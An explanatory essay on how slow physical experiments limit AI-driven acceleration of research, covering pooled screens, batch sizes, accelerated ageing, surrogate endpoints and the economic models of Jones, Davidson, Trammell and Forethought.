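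The Brunello CRISPR library has 77,441 guides for 19,114 genes, nearly all the human genes that code for proteins. In *Spatially Resolved Panoramic in vivo CRISPR Screen via Perturb-DBiT*, researchers put the library into colorectal cancer cells and injected the cells into mice to see which would form tumours in the lungs. Testing the genes in one pool took 35 days, the time the tumours needed to grow, whereas testing them one after another would have taken about 1,800 years. However, the piece of lung the researchers mapped contained only 235 different guides, so the number of tests that produce a result can be much smaller than the size of the pool.

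Biologists can also make several changes in each cell. *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq* describes a test of 585 gene knockouts in the hearts of adult mice, with a random combination in each cell. To estimate the effect of one gene, the software compares cells that lack it with cells that have it. The other knockouts are about equally common in both groups, so their effects mostly cancel. This applies the supplement's proposal to run complicated tests together and separate their effects afterwards, though separating them gets harder when knockouts change one another's effects.

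DNA-encoded libraries do something similar for drug molecules. Chemists attach a DNA tag to each molecule as a record of how they built it. They split the mixture among many wells, add a different building block and matching tag to each well, then pool everything and split it again. With 1,000 building blocks, three rounds of this produce a billion different molecules from 3,000 reactions. The chemists then expose the whole library to a target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick and read the tags of what remains. According to *New strategies to enhance the efficiency and precision of drug discovery*, this selection takes a few days and tens of micrograms of protein. By comparison, *Barcode-free hit discovery from massive libraries* puts a drug company's typical collection at 0.5 to 4 million separate compounds, which may have cost billions of dollars.

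The DNA tag restricts the chemistry because every reaction has to leave it intact. The selection shows only that a molecule sticks to the protein. A pooled screen therefore replaces a very wide search at one stage, but chemists still have to make the best candidates without their tags and test them in cells and then in animals.

### Rounds and batches

If each round of experiments needs the results of the one before, ten one-week rounds take ten weeks, whether each round tests a hundred samples or a million. Larger batches save time only if they make some rounds unnecessary.

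Suppose a biologist is improving an enzyme and has two candidate amino acids for each of 20 positions. The best choice at each position depends on the choices at earlier positions, but each correct choice visibly improves the enzyme. The biologist could settle one position a week, which takes 20 rounds of two variants each. Testing every combination at once would take one round, but would require 2²⁰ variants, or just over a million. There are also compromises:

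| Positions settled per round | Variants per round | Total variants | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

With *k* yes-or-no choices and *b* experiments per round, the number of rounds is about

k / log₂ b

The first increases in batch size save a lot of time for few extra variants. Going from two variants a week to 16 cuts the project from 20 weeks to five and only doubles the total number of variants. But going from 1,024 a week to a million saves only one week. With 40 positions, a single round would need about a trillion variants.

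The calculation assumes that the choices interact. If every position had its own separate effect, the biologist could test the original enzyme and 20 variants with one change each in a single round, then combine the best changes. How much parallel testing reduces the number of rounds therefore depends heavily on the problem. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) shows that running many tests per round does not reduce the number of rounds in the worst case for one broad class of problems, which resemble finding the lowest point of a bowl with sharp creases. *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (2018) shows that parallel tests enormously reduce the number of rounds for problems with diminishing returns, such as choosing where to put sensors when each new one adds less than the last.

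### What batches cost in practice

Tests on drug data suggest that the loss from working in batches is often small. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) ran simulated searches through ten collections of more than 100,000 compounds, with fewer than 1.5 percent active. Each search could test 500 compounds. The table compares the most successful batch method with a greedy one that always picks the compounds most likely to be active.

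| Compounds per round | Rounds | Active compounds found, best method | Active compounds found, greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 295 | 270 |
| 5 | 100 | 301 | 268 |
| 50 | 10 | 281 | 240 |
| 100 | 5 | 264 | 208 |

If each round took a week, the search with batches of 100 would finish in five weeks instead of nearly ten years, and the best method would still find 89 percent as many active compounds. This result strongly supports the case for parallel work. The greedy method loses more because its batches tend to contain near-duplicates. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes the same problem in real laboratories. One remedy is to choose each batch's experiments one at a time, lowering the score of any candidate close to one already chosen.

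Jiang and colleagues also proved that batch searches can do very badly. They constructed a problem in which each result gives a clue to where the next clue is, and the last clue leads to many active compounds. A search that tests one compound at a time can follow the clues, but a batch search wastes most of its tests on wrong guesses. In such cases, the advantage of testing one at a time grows roughly in proportion to the batch size.

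Tests on proteins gave similar results to the drug data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TALK*, used old measurements to compare ways of dividing 64 tests of single-mutation proteins into rounds, with the aim of predicting the effects of double mutations. One planned batch of 64 did about as well as four rounds of 16, eight rounds of eight or 64 rounds of one. The temperature search described earlier helps explain why. In its formulas, the uncertainty depended on which temperatures the chemist had tested, while the measured yields affected only the predictions. A planner can therefore calculate in advance which set of tests will reduce the uncertainty most. Choosing the most promising candidates, however, does depend on the results.

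Other comparisons show limits to how large a batch should be. In a computer search for new molecules, *TRACE* (2026) found no clear difference between batches of 5 and 40 with the same total number of tests. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that batches of up to 16 proteins needed fewer rounds but slightly more tests to reach a given result. On a simulated lung cancer task in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025), batches of up to 128 generally helped and larger ones hurt.

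Equipment sometimes limits how many experiments can run in parallel. *Machine Learning with Knowledge Constraints for Process Optimization* (2021), a solar-cell study, used batches of 20 because its slowest step, coating in a vacuum chamber, could treat up to 20 samples at once.

Nearly all of these comparisons replayed old data or used computer models, and none covers research on an open question, where the choice of the next experiment more often depends on the result of the last one. For example, a biologist who finds that a drug kills cells through an unknown protein has to identify the protein before designing a test that blocks it.

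### Trammell's limit on parallel research

AI could multiply researchers as well as experiments. In a July 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that this may help less than economic models usually assume (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

If a manufacturer doubles all its workers, machines and land, it can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Research offers no such guarantee, because two teams may produce the same idea, and a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing. Standard growth models allow for some diminishing returns, but they still assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. Trammell proposes a limit instead:

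effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount that parallelisation technology can use)

Parallelisation technology means anything that helps people or AIs divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. If current methods can usefully divide a project among at most 1,000 researchers, a million researchers won't finish it any sooner.

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so simulation can shorten research even without reducing the number of tests. In the enzyme example, a simulator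 that could test a million variants overnight would replace the 20 weekly rounds, though somebody would first have to measure enough real enzymes to make it accurate.

What happens in the long run depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. Trammell considers a world with fully automated research, in which better technology supports more AI researchers, who improve the technology further. There are three cases:

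- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it never holds research back, and the standard models' conclusions survive, including any explosive growth they predict.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs grow, growth still keeps accelerating, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not go on accelerating.

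Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data reveal little about where the other limit lies. AI could also raise that limit considerably in one jump, because AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training. And research could speed up without more researchers if each AI became better at research or if AI teams became more varied. At present their biases are strongly correlated, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The report therefore concludes only that the limit might delay an explosion in technology, and that hardly anyone has studied how large the effect is.

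Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period. Two recent experiments come close to this. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100. Agents working in teams kept improving for longer, and each extra agent between the tenth and the twentieth added about twice as much as when agents worked separately. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on one of them, but did no better on the fourth. Both results fit Trammell's view that extra researchers soon add little but better coordination raises the limit. However, the tasks ran on computers, where a test takes far less time than a cell culture.

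### Processes with their own clocks

Many experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. McCarty gives the figures for cells and notes that Alzheimer's disease develops over several decades. The other durations are rough typical values.

| Process | Typical duration | Ten dependent rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* divides | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| A human cell divides | 1 day | 10 days |
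| A laboratory mouse lives out its life | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| A trial follows patients to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks | 4 years | 40 years |
| An electric car's battery wears out in normal use | 12 years | 120 years |
| Alzheimer's disease progresses from the first brain changes to symptoms | 15 to 20 years | 150 to 200 years |

Ten rounds of the slower experiments would take too long, so researchers run only a few or look for something quicker to measure.

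### Faster organisms and accelerated ageing

Researchers can save time by studying an animal with a shorter life. The worm *C. elegans* lives for two to three weeks, so ten successive lifespan experiments would take about six months, compared with 25 years in mice. But the size of an effect often differs between species. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that mutations in a single gene, *daf-2*, could double the worm's lifespan. Ten years later, a French team removed one of the two copies of a related gene in mice, and the mice lived about 26 percent longer. The worm experiments had identified a real mechanism, but researchers still needed the slower mouse experiments to measure how much it mattered in a mammal.

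Engineers can age a battery faster by charging and discharging it without a break. A phone battery that goes through one cycle a day takes three years to complete about 1,100 cycles. A machine that completes a cycle every two hours needs three months. That leaves out the wear that happens while a battery sits idle, which engineers speed up with heat. The speed-up is approximately

exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

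where *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction that causes the wear, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.5 eV, going from 25 °C to 55 °C makes ageing about six times faster, so ten years of wear takes 20 months.

An error in the barrier greatly changes the predicted lifetime. If the barrier is really 0.3 eV, the speed-up is only threefold, and a battery that fails after 20 months in the oven will last just under five years in normal use instead of ten. Engineers can estimate the barrier by testing at several temperatures, but the cooler tests take longer. Heat can also hide some kinds of damage. Metallic lithium, for example, builds up inside batteries mainly when people charge them in the cold. Accelerated tests are therefore most reliable when engineers already know how a battery fails.

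### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In HIV trials, researchers measure the amount of virus in the blood over weeks or months instead of waiting to see who develops AIDS or dies. This works well because the virus causes AIDS, and drugs that suppress the virus reliably prevent it.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a bad surrogate. People who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a later trial of about 1,500 patients whose heartbeats had responded to encainide or flecainide, 63 of those who kept taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of those who received a placebo. Torcetrapib, the cholesterol drug discussed earlier, failed in a similar way. A surrogate that works for one kind of drug can mislead for another, because the new drug may have effects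 the surrogate doesn't capture.

Someone therefore has to run at least one long trial to find out whether improving the surrogate improves the outcome. Many later drugs of the same kind can then rely on that result, so researchers wait once rather than in every round. This saves a lot of time if the field develops many similar drugs, but little for the first drug that works in a new way.

A surrogate would save the most time in research on ageing. Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for extending human life may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, one that would stay accurate even when researchers design treatments to improve it. Researchers can use blood samples that people gave decades ago to find which biomarkers predicted an early death, without waiting decades more. But these samples can't show whether a new drug that improves the biomarker also lengthens life. Amodei acknowledges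 in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without anyone yet knowing that it had.

### Larger effects and larger trials

Amodei also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and it takes a large study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. For a trial that compares death rates in two equal groups, a standard estimate of the number of deaths needed is

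31.4 / (ln h)²

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 10 percent of untreated patients die each year, everybody joins the trial on the same day and the drug works at once.

| Effect on the death rate | Deaths needed | Time with 1,000 patients | Time with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
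| Falls by a fifth | 631 | 10.6 years | 8 months |
| Falls by half | 65 | 10 months | 1 month |

A much better drug makes the trial with 1,000 patients about 13 times shorter. Enrolling ten times as many patients helps even more with the weaker drug, because patients are followed at the same time, so deaths accumulate faster. In this case parallel work does make up for slow experiments, provided that enough people have the disease.

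The first COVID-19 vaccines had both advantages. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial began in late July 2020 and grew to about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 had caught the disease, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group. Amodei puts the path to approval at nine months and, from cases like this, expects future drugs to take about a year each. Ten years would then allow ten attempts in sequence, which fits his view that biology needs "a few tries" rather than hundreds.

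The calculation no longer works when the drug's effect is slow to appear. A treatment that prevents the first brain changes of Alzheimer's disease might produce no difference in symptoms for 15 years, whether the trial has 1,000 people or a million. Harms can also appear late, even when a drug's benefits are large and immediate. From the 1940s doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. A larger trial could have measured the risk more precisely, but researchers would still have had to wait for the daughters to grow up.

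## How much can research speed up while some tasks stay slow?

AI may make much of research fast and cheap while cell cultures and long trials take as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the effect on a single project whose budget stays divided the same way. But a laboratory that no longer had to pay for data analysis would spend the money on something else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones accounts for this shift in spending and asks how much faster a field would move on the same budget if AI became extremely good at some research tasks but not others.

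### Research as an average of many tasks

In Jones's model, researchers want to improve some quantity *Z*, such as how long patients survive a certain cancer. This involves many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a fraction, called the automation share. "Machines" here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The pace of progress is

pace = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

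Here *r* is the output of each task, ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises. The pace of progress depends on a kind of average of how much of each task gets done. The bottleneck parameter θ sets the kind of average, and so determines how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another.

Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of thinking to 100. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50.5. If θ is 0, it gives the geometric mean, 10. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 1.98, and even an infinite output of thinking would raise this only to 2. Jones assumes that θ is below zero and uses −1 in most examples. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean, because each task's time is one divided by its speed, and the times add up.

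### What infinitely productive machines would add

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in official figures, so Jones takes the machines' share to be one third. A laboratory that divides its budget this way might have a 90-day project, with 30 days of machine tasks and 60 days of human ones. If the machines become infinitely productive, their tasks take no time and the project goes 1.5 times faster. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 50% more people. If they divide the work perfectly, the human tasks take 40 days instead of 60, and the project is 2.25 times faster than the original 90 days.

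The same reasoning gives a general rule for θ = −1:

ceiling = 1 / q²

where *q* is the fraction of today's spending that goes on tasks AI can't speed up. One factor of 1/q comes from removing the other tasks, and the other from moving the money saved.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | q | Ceiling on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
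| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

For a tenfold speed-up, *q* can be at most 0.32, so AI would have to take over at least 53 percent of human tasks. (Jones rounds this to about 50.)

The ceilings of 4 and 225 assume that every furnace and particle accelerator also becomes infinitely productive, which contradicts the experimental bottleneck objection. If AI can speed up only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling when it takes over 90 percent of human tasks is 18 instead of 225. With the same limit on machine tasks, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 78 percent of human tasks.

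Real machines will also not be infinitely productive. Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks, and calculates how much more productive they must become to speed up research tenfold. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks humans still do, machines must be roughly 100 times as productive as now. If it takes over 80 percent, roughly ten times is enough. Automating more tasks therefore matters more than making machines more productive, but a tenfold speed-up needs some of both, because automating every human task with machines no better than today's would speed up progress only 2.25 times.

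These figures describe the jump in pace when AI improves. The long-run gain is probably smaller, because in many areas each further proportional improvement takes more research than the last. Still, if the ceiling of 1.44 applied to the whole economy, productivity growth would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. Over 150 years, that would raise living standards about 50-fold instead of 15-fold.

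### Where the replies enter the model

Simulation and robots raise the automation share by moving tasks from people, or from slow equipment, to fast machines. A robot that costs as much per experiment as the technician it replaces raises the automation share but leaves the pace of research unchanged. Better selection of experiments raises the output per experiment, so the same bench time produces more.

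The effect of each reply depends on whether laboratories can use the money they save to run more experiments. Suppose that physical experiments take 60 percent of both the time and the spending in some field, and AI makes everything else free. With θ = −1, the model gives these ceilings:

| Change to the experiments | Number of benches fixed | Money can buy more benches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.8 |
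| Simulation replaces half of the kinds of experiment | 3.3 | 11 |
| Better selection halves the number needed of every kind | 3.3 | 5.6 |

With a fixed number of benches, the results match those in the earlier Amdahl example. Simulation gains more from extra money because it eliminates whole kinds of experiment, so the laboratory can spend the budget for those experiments on the remaining ones.

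Cloud laboratories and new construction determine how soon a field can move from the middle column to the right-hand one. Even then, the right-hand figures are too high for a project with a large serial depth. Jones's model has no term for turnaround time, and it describes the output of a field better than the wait for a particular result. (Trammell's cap on parallel research would lower the figures further.)

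### The evidence for θ

The most direct evidence comes from research teams. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how the impact of a team's work depends on the impact its members usually have. If one member's papers typically receive 30 citations and another's receive 10, an ordinary average predicts 20 for their joint paper, while a harmonic mean predicts 15. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them. In the median field it was about −1, which corresponds to the harmonic mean.

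This is good evidence that weak collaborators hold back strong ones, but much weaker evidence that slow experiments would hold back AI. The study varied the people on a team, and a poor co-author may hold a paper back in ways that a shortage of furnaces does not. It also covers only the ordinary range of human ability, whereas the calculations above let machine productivity grow without limit.

Jones (2026) also argues from history in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Jones notes that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software can run in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have sped up tenfold, though Jones concedes that this is hard to measure.

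The history shows that a huge gain in one task need not transform a field, but it doesn't determine θ. No economist used to spend a lifetime on one calculation, so much of the gain was in work that nobody would have attempted. Economic questions may also have become harder as the easy ones ran out, which would hide some of the speed-up. At θ = −1, the ratio of spending on a task to spending on everything else should fall with the square root of the task's price, so a millionfold fall in the price of computing should reduce the ratio a thousandfold. Research budgets show no such fall, presumably because computers kept taking over new tasks. The record therefore mixes changes in machine productivity with changes in the automation share.

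Jones also points out that in many projects one failed task ruins the whole, as when an otherwise perfect rocket has no engine. This supports a θ of zero or less. But at exactly zero the speed-up has no ceiling, because enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, provided there is some of each. The rocket example is consistent with both a θ of −1 and a θ just below zero, and the size of the possible speed-up depends heavily on which is correct.

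### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest case for a higher θ. It concerns AI research, where the experiments are computer runs and the scarce input is computing power. Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving its own software faster and faster without more hardware. Sceptics take their θ from studies of labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. One study of US manufacturing implies a θ of about −0.4.

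Davidson gives thinking and computing power equal weight and holds the amount of computing power fixed. The table compares the resulting ceilings with those from Jones's method, in which the money saved buys more of the scarce input.

| θ | Ceiling, scarce input fixed | Ceiling, money can buy more |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 64 |
| 0 | None | None |

A modest change in θ therefore turns a doubling into a transformation. Several of Davidson's reasons for distrusting the low values apply to any science:

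- The studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. Using them to predict what happens when thinking becomes a million times more plentiful is an enormous extrapolation.
- They measure what happens when firms add more workers, not smarter or faster ones.
- Studies over longer periods find higher values. Charles Jones, a different economist, has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. In the long run, θ may be close to zero.

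For laboratory science, the argument about new methods is the strongest of these arguments. Cheap sequencing and computing already let one pooled genetic screen replace thousands of separate cultures. But nobody has found a comparable way to redesign trials for diseases that progress slowly.

Davidson's other arguments depend on features of AI research that a wet laboratory lacks:

- When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Better AI does not make a mouse cheaper in this way.
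- Researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller training runs. The nearest equivalents in biology are worms and surrogate endpoints, which sometimes mislead.
- In principle, enough AI labour could work through a computational experiment by hand, since the experiment is only arithmetic. A cell culture also depends on reaction rates that nobody has measured.
- Davidson thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, which would rule out a θ below about −0.3. This judgement comes partly from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with more labour.

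Davidson concludes that θ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Even if that is right, applying the figure to chemistry or medicine would be a mistake.

A commenter on Davidson's essay estimates that the computing power available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human research labour grew by three or four. If θ were low, labour should have become so scarce that extra computers were nearly useless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them. Instead, that share is growing. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simplest version of the model, but thought it weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, because those models have grown so much that companies may be able to run no more such experiments than before.

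Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, their estimate corresponded to a θ of about 0.6, which means no ceiling. When they counted near-frontier experiments, computing and labour appeared to be almost perfect complements, so extra labour alone would achieve almost nothing.

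The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Later work hasn't resolved the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it for future research.

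In another exchange in the comments, a commenter argues that nobody gets better at chemistry by experimenting on computer chips, because good judgement about what to try next comes from contact with experiments at the frontier. Davidson replies that AI could gain this experience faster than people do. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see ten of them, whereas an AI could learn from all 1,000. This would improve the choice of experiments, but somebody would still have to run all 1,000. Davidson also grants that the historical argument does not rule out a limit on how fast experiments can follow one another, because it concerns the amount of computing power rather than the wait for each result.

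### Mathematics, drugs and materials

Jones expects AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, and much less in drug development and particle physics. With θ = −1, AI can multiply progress by at most 400 in a field that spends 5 percent of its budget on tasks AI can't speed up. If the field spends 80 percent on such tasks, the limit is about 1.6.

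Results in 2026 fit this ordering. In mathematics, AI disproved Erdős's conjecture and produced the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Nothing comparable happened in drugs or materials. Isomorphic Labs had not yet started a clinical trial, Ginkgo produced a cheaper recipe, and the A-Lab produced a handful of promising battery materials.

One reason for the gap in drug discovery, according to Oettl (2026) in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, is that AI is currently best at generating designs, but researchers also have to decide which disease target to pursue and which mechanism might work. Similarly, AlphaFold made protein structures almost free, but Jones notes that drug designers still face many experimental steps after learning a protein's shape.

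The comparison is better evidence that fields differ in *q* than that θ is −1. If θ were −0.2, the field with 80 percent of its spending on slow tasks would have a ceiling of 3.8, still far below that of mathematics. Timing also exaggerates the contrast. A mathematician can check a proof within weeks or less, but a drug that AI designed unusually quickly in 2025 would still be years from approval. A count of solved problems also doesn't show how much mathematics has sped up, because nobody has a good measure of how fast it was moving before.

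Fast progress in mathematics might still speed up the rest of the economy, as Forethought argues. Jones doubts this because the economy has its own bottlenecks. As goods such as food and computers become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever has not improved, so the slow sectors have more effect on overall growth. Similarly, a cure for heart disease would save many lives, but the survivors would still be at risk from cancer and dementia, each of which needs its own experiments.

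## What do forecasts assume about experiments?

In Jones's equations, much depends on whether enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Published forecasts make very different assumptions about this, often without stating them. Most of the detailed models cover only AI research, where experiments run on computers. The two best-known forecasts for science in general, Amodei's and Forethought's, do cover physical experiments.

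### Amodei's tenfold speed-up

Amodei's forecast has no equations. He estimates that biology gets roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR or genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. If AI made such discoveries at least ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

Amodei thinks talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do, partly because the same few people tend to make them and partly because many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. This example doesn't clearly support his view, because during those years researchers also had to show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and then find the molecules that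 guide the cut. Cleverer people would still have had to do this work, though they might have done it much sooner.

Amodei accounts for the experimental bottleneck by forecasting a tenfold speedup in biology rather than a hundredfold one. The figure is a former biologist's informed guess, based on the delays in each experiment. Other assumptions would give slower progress. If major discoveries drove half of progress and the other half did not speed up at all, biology would move 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5) instead of ten times. This is a pessimistic case, because Amodei expects most of the other half to follow from the discoveries. And if each attempt at a drug took three years instead of the one he expects, a decade would allow only three attempts in sequence.

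Amodei does not treat the limit as permanent. AI might, for instance, find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. A forecast that uses one fixed number for the bottleneck would not account for such changes.

### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts an explicit number on physical experiments. It starts from a standard equation for the growth of technology:

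growth rate = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Forethought sets λ to 0.75, which means that doubling research effort makes progress only 1.7 times faster, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. It sets β, which reflects how much harder progress gets as technology advances, to 2.4. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ and estimated β from data for 1930 to 2015.

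Research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year. In the long run this makes technology grow by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. A century of progress in a decade would need ten times that rate, which takes two increases in effort:

1. Effort jumps by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, which makes technology grow ten times as fast.
2. Effort then grows by 40 percent a year for ten years, to keep up with the rising difficulty. That is another factor of 29.

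Multiplying the two gives about 620. Forethought rounds this up to roughly 1,000, then multiplies by ten to account for experiments and equipment, so AI research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold.

The factor of ten looks arbitrary, but a footnote gives a formula that supports it. The footnote divides research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P:

S = C^γ × P^(1−γ)

Forethought sets γ to 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending in US National Science Foundation data. If physical inputs don't grow, C has to grow by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,750, which is close to 10,000.

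The weak point is γ, because the result is extremely sensitive to it and its value is taken from a budget category, spending on labour. That category includes the people who prepare samples and look after mice. If half of the spending pays for such work, γ falls to 0.35 and the requirement rises from about 10,000 to about 95 million. Forethought points out that AI may also take over some work now counted as non-labour spending, which would push γ back up.

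### Ten million or ten billion?

Forethought compares the requirement with a conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers. In that scenario, the efficiency of AI algorithms improves 10,000-fold and the computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold. Together these multiply AI research effort by ten million over the decade, or about fivefold a year. The paper's table lists the ten million figure, but its conclusion gives the conservative figure as ten billion. The web version has the same mismatch.

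The correct figure must be ten million, since it is the product of the two components. AI effort would therefore exceed the 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of 1,000, not a million. The conclusion still holds if γ is 0.7. If γ is 0.35, the requirement is 95-million-fold growth, so ten-million-fold growth falls short, whereas ten-billion-fold growth would have been enough.

### A fixed penalty and a ceiling

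Under a fixed penalty, AI effort must grow ten times more than it would have to without experiments, and a large enough increase in AI will always make up for that. More AI can't overcome a ceiling, because beyond some point extra thinking achieves almost nothing until there are more experiments.

Forethought's formula has no ceiling, since it is the special case in which the bottleneck parameter θ is zero. With the same 70 and 30 percent weights, a lower θ gives

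S = (0.7 × C^θ + 0.3 × P^θ)^(1/θ)

The table shows the effective research effort needed when physical inputs stay at today's level (P = 1). Making a century of progress in a decade requires an effort of about 620.

| Growth in AI effort | Fixed tenfold penalty | θ = 0 | θ = −0.4 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1,000 | 631 | 17.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 79,000 | 20.1 | 3.3 |
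| 10 billion | 1 billion | 10 million | 20.3 | 3.3 |

In the two right-hand columns, it hardly matters whether AI effort grows ten million-fold or ten billion-fold. Laboratory capacity matters a great deal. Putting these ceilings into Forethought's growth equation gives the most progress possible in a decade, even with unlimited AI from the first day:

| θ | Years of progress, physical inputs fixed | Years of progress, ten times the physical inputs |
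|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 112 | 168 |
| −0.4 | 45 | 95 |
| −1 | 18 | 55 |

A century of progress in a decade therefore requires either a θ of about −0.2 or higher, or a rapid expansion of laboratories. Forethought expects such an expansion, so the forecast depends on how fast people can build, staff and automate laboratories, which the factor of ten does not represent. Even the lowest figure in the table, 18 years of progress in ten, would be nearly twice the normal pace.

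Another footnote, which Forethought credits to Phil Trammell, comes closer to modelling serial depth. In this version, AI researchers first take on the work that is easiest to divide, until most of what remains is waiting for experiments that must be run one after another. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth.

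Raising growth tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 percent, would take about a 160,000-fold increase in effort. A ten-million-fold increase would raise growth to 19.6 percent. But this version of the calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of research, and Forethought concedes that the case no longer seems clear once that is included. The concession deserves more attention than a footnote, because waiting for serial experiments is a large part of the experimental bottleneck objection.

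### Models of experiments on computers

Davidson's compute-centric model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The median estimate was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than ten months and a 10 percent chance of more than 12 years. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help along the way and five if it does.

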